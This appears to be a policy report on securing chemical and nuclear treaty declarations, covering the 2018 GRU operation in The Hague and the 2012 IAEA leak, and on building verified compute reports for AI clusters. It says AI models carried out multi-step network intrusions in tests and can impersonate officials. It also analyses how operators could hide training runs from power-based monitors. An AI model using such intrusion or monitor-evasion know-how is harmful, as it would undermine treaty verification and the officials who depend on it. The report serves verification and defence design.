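On 13 April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service stopped a team of Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters, and the Dutch authorities escorted them out of the country the same day. The defence minister informed parliament six months later in *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2018). The officers had equipment for intercepting and manipulating wifi traffic and were preparing to break into OPCW networks. Investigators found that the equipment had also been active in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia.

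The minister described preparations rather than a successful break-in, and she did not mention declarations. The operation therefore probably exposed no declaration data, although neither she nor the OPCW explicitly ruled out such exposure. The OPCW (2018) said it had observed more cyber activity since early that year and had taken measures against it, but did not say whether any of that activity had succeeded.

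SIX had been running for nearly four years by then. Its encryption would have protected a declaration that crossed the building's wifi in encrypted form, but not one that a staff member had already opened. A team outside the building might also hope to capture a password or something else that would help it get further into the network. The case shows that at least one state considered the OPCW's networks worth sending officers abroad for, and secretariats have to plan for opponents with that much money and patience.

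### The old IAEA server

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published data it had taken from an IAEA server. The data included contact details for more than 100 scientists, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The group wanted the scientists to demand an investigation into Israel's nuclear programme.

The IAEA said it had shut down the server some time earlier. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012) reported that the agency's experts had been working to remove a "possible vulnerability" even before the theft. The server still held its data, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012). A retired server is easy to neglect because nobody uses it, but an intruder can still read any data left on it.

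Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said he was confident that the group Parastoo had not stolen safeguards information, but that the agency was still analysing the case and did not know everything (AFP, *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked*, 2012). The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* reports that Parastoo later claimed to have confidential information too. Jeffrey Lewis, an outside expert quoted there, thought the first batch of data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy and that the scientists had nothing to do with safeguards. Nothing public seems to confirm that the group obtained any declarations, but the IAEA gave its assurance before it had finished its investigation.

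### Breaches since 2022

The OPCW publishes a yearly count of confirmed confidentiality breaches, which was 14 in 2022, 26 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The target for 2024 was no more than 14. About one breach in each of the last two of these years fell into the most serious group.

The OPCW does not describe the individual breaches, but it says that states had sometimes sent confidential information to the Secretariat insecurely, and that this happened less often in 2024 after the OPCW trained national authorities. Some of the breaches therefore probably involved declarations or letters about declarations. The training may have helped, but the fall from 26 to 23 breaches is weak evidence of that, because a count of this size can easily vary by about five from year to year by chance.

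The OPCW's independent internal auditors planned two audits of its information technology for 2024, the year it moved its most sensitive data to a new environment. They carried out neither, because the auditor's term ended and the office was reorganising. Their work that year covered contracts, purchase orders, education grants and travel, and risk management. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat also carries out regular security audits of SIX. These may well be thorough, but the Secretariat does not seem to publish the results.

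The IAEA does not seem to publish a similar count. No theft of declaration data from the State Declarations Portal between 2023 and 2026 seems to have been made public. A skilled intruder would try to leave no trace, and neither organisation has to announce every incident, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence of how often anyone has tried.

### A valid signature on a false report

A state can submit a false declaration even through a perfectly secure system. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons. In 2026 the OPCW reported further evidence that the former government had withheld information about the extent of its programme. After that government fell, OPCW teams working with the new authorities visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples at three of them. An August 2025 sample from one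 of the three had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

No check on the file could have revealed the omission. The inspectors needed access to the places that the declaration had left out.

A secure channel can make this problem slightly worse if readers trust a report more because it arrived with a valid signature. Analysts can avoid that by recording separately whether the report is authentic and how much evidence supports its contents.

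### A substituted public key

Suppose the Secretariat has accepted the impostor's key (3, 51) from the earlier example instead of the authority's real key (3, 55).

The impostor holds the matching private exponent, 11. He reports 9 tonnes and signs the figure by raising 9 to the power 11, dividing by 51 and keeping the remainder, 15. The Secretariat raises 15 to the power 3, divides by 51 and gets the remainder 9, which matches the reported figure, so it accepts the false report. When the real authority reports 4 tonnes with its signature of 49, the same check gives 43 instead of 4, so the Secretariat rejects the genuine report.

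| Who signs | Reported figure | Signature | Result with the impostor's key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The impostor | 9 | 15 | 9 | Accepted |
| The authority | 4 | 49 | 43 | Rejected |

Staff would therefore discover the problem when the first genuine report arrived, provided they investigated the failure instead of just asking for another key. A state that files once a year might not send anything for months. In the meantime, the Secretariat would encrypt its letters to that official with the impostor's key, although the impostor would need access to the official's account or the server to collect them.

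If the official instead has a false key for the Secretariat, the impostor can read any file of hers that he intercepts, but he cannot change it without invalidating her signature. The Secretariat could not decrypt the file, so she would never receive the staff member's email confirming decryption. But if the impostor re-encrypted the file with the real key and passed it on, the delivery would look normal to both sides.

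Comparing the whole fingerprint by telephone prevents both kinds of substitution, provided that the caller uses a number he already had.

### What metadata can reveal

Someone who cannot decrypt a file may still learn roughly how much it contains, in addition to its sender and date, because encryption usually does not hide a file's approximate length. Each line of a fixed-format nuclear accounting report has 80 characters, so a 20-line report has 1,600 characters and an 80-line report has 6,400. Compression makes this estimate less precise, but a report four times its usual size would probably still stand out, and it might mean that a plant had moved an unusual amount of material.

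Records of a secretariat's letters can reveal relationships between states. If the records of SIX showed that the OPCW had sent one letter each to two states on an otherwise quiet day, an observer could guess that it was asking about a transfer discrepancy, and therefore that the two states trade in a scheduled chemical. The observer could infer much less from a mailing to 44 states at once.

States and secretariats could hide most of this by padding every file to the same size with meaningless data and sending files on a fixed schedule, even when there is nothing to report. If 94 states each sent a one-megabyte file every month, the traffic would total only 94 megabytes a month. Urgent reports would be harder to hide. A special report on missing nuclear material cannot wait for the next scheduled file, although a weekly schedule would make it less conspicuous.

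The names of users are also sensitive, because an intruder who learns which official submits a country's declarations knows whose computer to attack. The scientists named in 2012 faced public pressure from strangers, although the stolen data included no known safeguards secrets.

### Dependence on outside suppliers

Neither organisation writes all its own software. The OPCW warns users that SIX contains third-party applications it does not fully control, and it accepts no responsibility if those applications fail or their makers withdraw them. States must buy, install and maintain any software or hardware they need at their end.

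A flaw in one supplier's product can affect many states at once. As of 2021 the IAEA's portal relied on RSA SecurID tokens for login codes. In 2011 intruders broke into RSA's network and stole information about those tokens, and the company later offered to replace customers' devices. The theft did not affect the portal, which opened six years later, but a similar one today could weaken one of the two login factors for every user. An intruder who got past the login would still lack the private keys needed to read the files, which is why the IAEA and the OPCW are right to use several layers of security.

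The terms of SIX also forbid users to decompile or reverse engineer its components. Such clauses are common in software licences, and the OPCW may have had to accept them from its suppliers. But they bar a government from taking the software apart to look for hidden flaws before trusting it with OPCW Highly Protected files. The OPCW could address that concern by letting experts from a few member states inspect the code under a secrecy agreement, or by publishing a summary of each security audit.

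Encrypting a declaration before upload limits what a malicious portal supplier could read. It does not help if the encryption software on the official's own computer is faulty, because that software handles the declaration before it is encrypted. States should therefore choose and update this software with at least as much care as the OPCW takes with the portal.

### Files stored for a future quantum computer

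A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor the very large numbers that RSA relies on, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, and could also break the other public-key methods in common use. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an intruder can copy encrypted declarations now and keep them until one is available to decrypt them.

Whether this matters depends on how long the information has to stay secret. Files are at risk if

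years of secrecy needed + years until the new encryption is in use > years until a quantum computer can break the old one

Suppose that in 2026 a company wants its customer list to stay secret for ten years, the secretariat needs five years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer able to break the current encryption will exist in twelve years, in 2038. Ten plus five is more than twelve, so some files sent before the change are at risk. A file sent in 2027 is safe because it has to stay secret only until 2037, but one sent in 2030 has to stay secret until 2040, and an intruder who kept a copy could read it two years too early. The layout of a nuclear plant may stay sensitive for the plant's whole life, so even a file sent in 2026 could be exposed.

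In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for replacement methods meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM protects the one-off key that encrypts a file, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to complete their move to such methods by 2035.

Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA seems to have published a migration plan. The SIX terms of May 2025 do not mention quantum computers and leave the details of encryption to guidelines on the OPCW's website for members. Murray and colleagues did not discuss the subject in their 2021 account of the IAEA's portal, but they wrote three years before the standards appeared. Either organisation may have plans that it shares only with its members.

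The cryptography on the declaration channels should be fairly easy to change. SIX has few users, and the OPCW has had all of them replace their keys before. This time they would also need new software, and the secretariats would have to accept both the old and new methods for a while. Many systems use the two together during a transition, so that an intruder has to break both.

Instruments will take longer to move to quantum-resistant signatures. Some of the IAEA's surveillance cameras may need new hardware, because they sign pictures inside sealed housings. The change is less urgent in one respect, since a forger can't fake a new picture until he has a working quantum computer, and copying today's pictures doesn't help him. Old signatures could still become a problem in a dispute. If somebody can calculate a state's old private key in 2038, he can sign a false declaration and date it 2026.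 The secretariats can guard against this by storing a hash of each original file, with its date, under a quantum-resistant signature before then.

### What AI changes

The OPCW Director-General's 2024 statement on internal control lists AI as one of the organisation's global risks. It mentions data breaches and cyberattacks on chemical plants, but not the declaration system in particular.

In tests in 2026, AI models carried out long sequences of intrusion steps in simulated networks, work that until recently needed a skilled person. This matters most for small targets. An intelligence service could already send a team to The Hague, but it might not have put the same effort into breaking into the computer of a national authority with ten declarable plants. If each attempt takes little effort with AI, an attacker can try every such authority.

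In the earlier example, 35 governments held copies of redacted declarations. If cheaper attacks raised each government's annual chance of a leak from 1 to 3 percent, the annual chance of at least one leak would rise from 30 to 66 percent. The 1 and 3 percent figures are invented, and better defences could lower the risk instead, but a modest change in each government's risk can greatly change the chance of at least one leak.

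Impersonation is probably the most immediate problem for key exchange. AI can write a convincing email in an official's language asking the Secretariat to replace her key, and can imitate her voice by phone. A staff member who calls the official back on a number already on file is much harder to deceive than one who trusts an incoming call.

AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, so secretariats have to install updates faster. The OPCW may struggle to do so. In 2024 it processed only 80 percent of requests for new SIX accounts within five working days, against a target of 100 percent, because key members of the support team were absent. Installing updates is a different job, but if the same few people do both, absences could delay urgent updates too.

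Defenders can use AI to look for flaws in their own code and for unusual logins. If the AI handles confidential records, they would need to run it inside the secure network. None of the tests suggests that AI can break well-implemented encryption, so an AI-assisted intruder, like any other, has to look for a place where the declaration is readable or a key is badly protected.

### Would paper be safer?

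The alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

| Channel | Who could read the declaration on the way | Could someone change it unnoticed? | Usual delay | What one failure affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pouch | Anyone who opens the bag | Yes, with a good forgery | Days or longer | One state's delivery |
| Ordinary post | Anyone who opens the envelope | Yes, more easily | Days or longer | One state's delivery |
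| Plain email | Anyone with access to either mailbox or a mail server | Yes | Seconds | Possibly years of messages |
| SIX or the IAEA's portal | Only someone with the right private key | No, if the keys are genuine and safe | Minutes | Every user, if the portal is down |

Plain email is the worst choice for a confidential declaration because it leaves readable copies in several places. A diplomatic pouch is much better, since a remote intruder can't open it. But it is slow, and someone can copy an unencrypted CD sent this way without leaving a trace.

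A secretariat that uses only paper still has to pay for a secure building, with fences and guards. After intruders entered the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021, the organisation strengthened the areas that hold its most sensitive material, and it estimated in its 2024 statement that the remaining work on the perimeter would cost €6 million. Somebody also still has to type the figures from paper declarations into a computer before staff can compare them.

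Most of the serious risks are the same whichever channel a state uses, because the official prepares the declaration on the same computer whether she uploads it or prints it, and the Secretariat stores the contents in the same database. Electronic filing adds the risks of stolen keys, exposed metadata and a shared portal that can fail for all its users, but it makes the file much harder to read or change in transit.

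The exchange is clearly worthwhile for states that would otherwise use post or plain email, and more of these states are using SIX. Based on percentages in OPCW (2026) and its previous update, African states accounted for about 5 of its users in April 2025 and about 12 a year later. The benefit is less clear for a state with a reliable diplomatic pouch and few deadlines, which loses little by continuing to deliver by hand.

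Keeping hand delivery available also protects states that use SIX, as long as they practise it. An authority that has not sent a courier for five years may find on 30 March that nobody in The Hague knows where to take the CD. Couriers could not replace a channel that carried hourly compute reports, so such a channel would need a different backup.

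## What a report on a computing cluster would contain and how often it would be needed

No treaty requires states to report on AI computing clusters, the groups of linked chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments reached several new understandings about AI in November 2026, but none seems to include such a duty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

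The San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE, Japan, the UK and others signed, is about protecting AI supply chains (The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026)). A France-led declaration promises early warnings of serious AI incidents, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as voluntary. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, it covers principles and risk assessment and exempts national security.

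A compute report from a state to an international body is only a proposal, but some governments already collect part of the same information from companies, or plan to.

### The closest existing duties

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring compute reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out or planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

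The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. It called the information "extremely sensitive" but planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. The rule was based on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, and the bureau does not seem to have finalised it.

| Duty | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Frequency | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | Companies to the Commerce Department | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations, clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Never finalised, it seems |
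| US chip export rule | Exporters to the Commerce Department | Advanced chips for US-owned users in five countries | Monthly | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Model developers to the European Commission | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it | In force |
| EU energy reporting | Data centres to a European database | At least 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Yearly, by 15 May | In force |
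| California's frontier AI law | Large developers to the state | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Risk summaries about every three months, serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers to the state | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Malaysian disclosure law | Data centres to the government | Chips under US export controls | No interval announced | Bill expected in 2027 |

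All of these reports go from companies to public authorities, so they would cover only the first step of the chain that chemical and nuclear declarations follow. Most also leave out the cluster itself. Reports under the EU's AI Act are about a model, and those under the two state laws are about risks and incidents. The EU's energy reports identify data centres but don't include the number of AI chips.

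The American export rule comes closer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters who file monthly reports do not need one if the user has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s.

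Malaysia wants data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. Of the country's 117 approved data centre projects, 55 have started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The trade minister said that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them. But his ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in that article, said that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that a company that rents out only the building and power may not know who uses the chips. A national authority for compute would have the same difficulty collecting this information before it could report it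 abroad.

### A large training run can finish in a month

The right frequency depends on how quickly a cluster can do something that its government or other states would want to know about. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the 2024 proposal. The time to reach the limit is

days = limit ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that it achieves in practice. It is often well below 100 percent even when the chip is busy all day, because the chip has to wait for data. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation performs

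100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

and reaches 10²⁶ in about 29 days. Chips two and a half times as fast would need less than 12 days.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Share of the limit used each day |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10.6 years | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 0.35% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 35% |

Suppose a company decides on 16 January 2027 to start such a run and begins the same day on the cluster of 100,000 chips. The run passes the limit in mid-February. Under the 2024 proposal, the next quarterly notice would be due on 15 April, two months after the run passed the limit. On the OPCW's annual calendar, the report would be due at the end of March 2028, by which time the cluster could have completed 15 runs of this size.

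The 2024 proposal partly solved this by requiring companies to report planned runs. A company that intended in October to start the run in January would have had to include it in the notice of 15 October. Companies usually plan large runs months in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so the quarterly notices would have included most of them. They would not have included a run decided on suddenly, as in the example, or one that the company chose to hide.

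Even then, the bureau might not have known much before the run ended. The company had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 more if the answer was incomplete and another seven if it wanted something clarified. That adds up to 51 days, not counting the time officials needed to read the answers.

The example cluster passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. If the developer then took the full two weeks allowed for notifying the Commission, which is comparatively short, the run would already be 58 percent of the way to 10²⁶. The two weeks normally start earlier, because developers usually know in advance that a model will pass the threshold.

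Officials also need time to act on a report. If they need a week to check a figure and contact the operator, they have to notice the run by its 22nd day to stop it before the limit. Daily reports would give them many chances to notice it, but monthly reports might give them none. A run on a million chips would finish in less than a week, so officials could not stop it in time even with hourly reports. For the largest clusters, states would therefore need advance notice of each large run, and would use frequent reports mainly to check that the operator was keeping to the plan.

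### Draft records for a cluster

Facts about a cluster go out of date at different speeds. A data centre takes a year or more to build and stays where it is, but its operator can move chips out by truck in an afternoon or give them a new task in minutes. A single report covering everything would either come too rarely to keep track of the tasks or repeat unchanged details, such as the address, every hour.

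| Kind of data | What it covers | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Slow facts | Owner, site, number of chips, power capacity | Yearly, and within 30 days of a change |
| Events | Chips installed, moved or retired | Within a day, with routine replacements listed monthly |
| Use | Chip-hours, energy, large training runs | Daily, or hourly for clusters that could reach the limit within a few days |
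| Planned large runs | Expected start, size and site | At least 30 days before the start |

Routine replacements need separate treatment because chips often fail. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips fail each year, the operator replaces about 14 a day. Reporting each replacement individually would make it hard to notice the transfer of 1,500 chips to another site.

Suppose Neptune, the fictitious state from the nuclear examples, has the cluster of 100,000 chips. Its records might look like the invented entries below. No organisation has adopted such a format.

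| Field | Unit or format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Site record** | | |
| Site code | Permanent code | NN-C04 |
| Owners of the building and of the chips, and operator | Names and countries of headquarters | Three companies |
| Location | Latitude and longitude | One point for each building |
| Chips | Model and number | Model X, 100,000 |
| Peak speed per chip | Operations a second, at a stated number of bits | 10¹⁵ at 16 bits |
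| Network speed between machines | Gbit/s | 400 |
| Linked sites | Site codes | NN-C05 |
| Power capacity | MW | 150 |
| **Event record** | | |
| Event number | Unbroken sequence for each site | 212 |
| Type of event | Installed, received, sent or retired | Sent |
| Time | Date and time, UTC | 20 February 2027, 14:00 |
| Chips | Model, number and serial numbers | Model X, 1,500, list attached |
| From and to | Site codes | NN-C04 to NN-C05 |
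| Correction to | Earlier event number | Blank |
| **Use record** | | |
| Period | Start and end, UTC | 29 January 2027, 00:00 to 24:00 |
| Time available | Chip-hours | 2,400,000 |
| Time spent on large training runs | Chip-hours | 2,400,000 |
| Time spent on other work | Chip-hours | 0 |
| Average utilisation | Percent of peak speed | 40 |
| Energy used | MWh | 2,880 |
| Large run | Code and start date | R-07, 16 January 2027 |
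| Operations on this run so far | Operations | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Expected to pass 10²⁶ | Date | 13 February 2027 |

Some of these fields prevent misunderstandings about units. The 2024 proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A state that counted it as one would report half as many operations for the same work. The number of bits matters too, because many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a report omitted the number of bits, an operator could seem to double its cluster's speed by giving the 8-bit figure instead of the 16-bit one.

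The field for linked sites makes it harder to split a cluster to stay below a threshold. The 2024 proposal treated machines as one cluster if they were connected at more than 300 Gbit/s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 2026 export rule adds up computing power across data centres that share work, even if the connection is only digital.

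Power capacity and energy used have to be separate fields because the two can differ widely. Malaysia's trade minister gave the example of a data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW. Neptune's cluster can draw 150 MW but averaged 120 MW on 29 January, so it used 2,880 MWh over the 24 hours.

Energy figures are a useful check on the rest of the record. If Neptune reported that the chips were idle but the electricity company had delivered 2,880 MWh, someone would have to explain the discrepancy. Energy figures are much less useful for counting chips. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA. Neptune's 120 MW could supply 100,000 chips that need 1.2 kW each, including cooling, or 60,000 that need 2 kW.

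It is also unclear which sites should have to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a duty to declare every data centre above about 5 MW but recommends monitoring the chips instead. There are hundreds or thousands of such data centres, and some run classified government networks that no state would want to open to inspectors. The paper cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a threshold based on AI chips would still spare many banks and web hosts from filing unnecessary reports.

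If companies filed every day, software would have to fill in most of the use record from the cluster's own logs, because preparing it by hand would take too much time. The bureau estimated that its 2024 rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 83 hours per report with 15 companies filing four times a year. If the same companies filed daily without increasing that total, they would have less than an hour for each report.

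### How far the chemical and nuclear model applies

Several proposals for AI agreements borrow directly from the existing treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities and opened them to inspection. The draft would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. According to its commentary, large data centres should be fairly easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

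*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would track their most advanced chips and export them in large quantities only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares the IAEA's tools one by one with the needs of AI verification, taking the view that nuclear safeguards can inform and perhaps guide such verification.

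Chips are solid objects with serial numbers, so a state can account for them much as it accounts for fuel assemblies. If Neptune starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 2,000, sends 1,500 elsewhere and retires 300, it should have 100,200. If inspectors count 100,190, ten are missing, and inspectors can identify them by serial number. A second state's report of the chips it received would provide a further check. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that a US House committee has approved a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would go further by requiring location tracking for exported chips.

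Computation is much harder to account for. Neptune's cluster has 2.4 million chip-hours available every day, and the hours used for training, used for other work and left idle always add up to that total. If the operator uses 2 million chip-hours for a secret training run and reports them as answering customers' questions, the total is still correct. An inspector can weigh stored uranium a week later but can't go back and measure how yesterday's chip-hours were used. The inspector has to rely on indirect evidence such as logs, electricity bills and saved copies of the model.

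*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, combines six layers of checks. Some are on the chips, some are outside them, and some rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The techniques it analyses include network taps, sensors that estimate how much computing a cluster does, and repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the results agree. Repeating the computation is perhaps the nearest equivalent to reweighing uranium in a nuclear inspection, but it requires the operator to keep the data and code that the checkers need.

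Changes of use are also harder to detect in a cluster than in a chemical plant. A plant usually needs new equipment, or at least a thorough cleaning, before it can make something very different, which gives inspectors something to look for. A cluster can answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night, and the building looks the same from a satellite. Under the 2026 export rule, operators need a new licence if chips bought for one purpose later give Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold allows. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Applying that exemption requires knowing what the chips are doing, which a count of them can't show.

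Information about use is also more sensitive than most of what a chemical plant declares. A competitor who saw Neptune's daily records would know when the company started its new model, how large the run was and roughly when it would finish. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible AI agreements. Their group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while both protect their most important secrets. It notes that a scheme that works for road traffic totals may be impractical for state secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) is fairly hopeful that new tools can make AI rules credible without exposing secrets, but states would have to trust those tools before sending anything valuable through them.

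States could make the reports less sensitive by giving ranges, as they do for Schedule 3 chemicals, but the ranges would have to be narrow. If one range covered everything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the example run would enter it on the third day and stay there for 26 days, so the daily reports would look the same until the run passed the limit. If each range covered a tenth of the limit, the reported range would change about every three days. Inspectors would have ample warning, but a competitor who obtained the reports could again work out the speed of the run.

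The nuclear and chemical model is therefore a good basis for the site and event records but a poor one for the use record. A treaty could start with sites and chips, which states can declare in forms much like those they already fill in, and add daily use reports once there was a way to check them. Until then, other states would know how many chips Neptune had and where, and could calculate the largest run it could carry out, but they would have to rely on Neptune's own account of what it was running.

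## How an automated channel for compute reports could be built

Neptune's national authority could send the yearly site record for its cluster through a channel much like SIX. The use record is harder, because it is due every day or every hour and depends on readings from 100,000 chips. If each chip produces one record an hour, the cluster produces 2.4 million records a day. At 200 bytes each, they come to 480 MB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can carry in less than 40 seconds. However, the people who run today's channels could not handle that many records.

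| Practice in SIX | With one report an hour from each cluster |
|---|---|
| An official signs every file | One cluster needs 8,760 signatures a year, about 35 times the number of documents that all states together sent through SIX in the latest year |
| A staff member writes to confirm decryption | At five minutes per email, 50 clusters mean 100 hours of work a day |
| Each state has up to four users | Each user works 42 hours a week just to keep one person on duty, with no holidays or illness |
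| Users log in with a code from a token | Somebody has to enter a code every hour, including at 3 a.m. |

An official could leave her private key on a server that signs everything automatically, but her signature would then no longer show that she had looked at the report. It would be clearer to give the server its own key and have her sign a monthly summary.

### Which parts exist

Nobody seems to have joined the necessary parts into a working channel for compute reports, though several exist separately.

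| Step | What would happen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Counters in the chips record their activity, and outside sensors check them | Counters exist; a researcher has tested an outside sensor on one chip |
| Signing | The chip or a device at the site signs each record | Chips can sign a report about their software; signed records of use exist only in a limited form |
| Collection | The operator stores the records and computes totals and one hash | Similar software runs in other fields |
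| National check | The authority's software compares the totals with the site and event records | Proposed |
| Transmission | A gateway at the site sends the hash and totals on a schedule | The IAEA and the CTBTO have automatic links for sensor data; none exists for compute reports |
| Receipt | A server signs a receipt and looks for gaps | Proposed |
| Audit | Inspectors ask for records at random and compare them with other evidence | Proposed |

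### Measuring the work

Software can read each chip's counters, but the operator controls that software. An outside sensor avoids this problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, answered prompts or stood idle. The detection software learned only the pattern of declared work (answering prompts and idling) and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 bursts of training hidden among the prompts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

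At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though an estimate based on a single alarm is unreliable. A large secret run would set off thousands of sensors together, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. They would have more trouble if a software update changed the current on every chip at once. Kimpson tested only a small model on a single chip.

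One meter on the site's power feed would be much cheaper than 100,000 probes. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a simulation in which five minutes of readings were enough to find at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. An hourly energy total would not show the cycle, so this check needs a separate data stream, but at two 8-byte readings a second the stream is only 1.4 MB a day.

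An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, it also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent, which would stretch Neptune's 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. The power data were simulated, so the detector might perform worse in a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

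Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training, because the energy an operation needs depends on the data, the voltage and the number of bits. An operator can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The last column below applies the paper's shares to Neptune's cluster, which may behave differently.

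| What inspectors have | Hidden work, as a share of the cluster's peak capacity | Time for hidden work to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, theoretical worst case | Up to 116% | 10 days or more |
| Power readings only, with a schedule designed to cheat | At least 41% | 28 days or less |
| Power readings and the ability to re-run declared work, under the strictest conditions | Up to 5.9% | 196 days or more |

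The worst case exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. Neptune's declared run uses 40 percent of peak capacity, so 41 percent is enough for a second run of the same size. Inspectors therefore could not rely on power readings alone to measure use.

### Signing at the chip or at the site

Some chips can already sign statements about themselves, a process called attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper chips. A computer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip includes the number in a report, which it signs with its own private key. The operator cannot reuse an old report because it would contain the wrong number.

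Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features that use encryption to hide data even from the computer's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signed report identifies the software loaded at launch, and that newer chips also encrypt the links between chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that confidential computing slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and a larger one by almost nothing.

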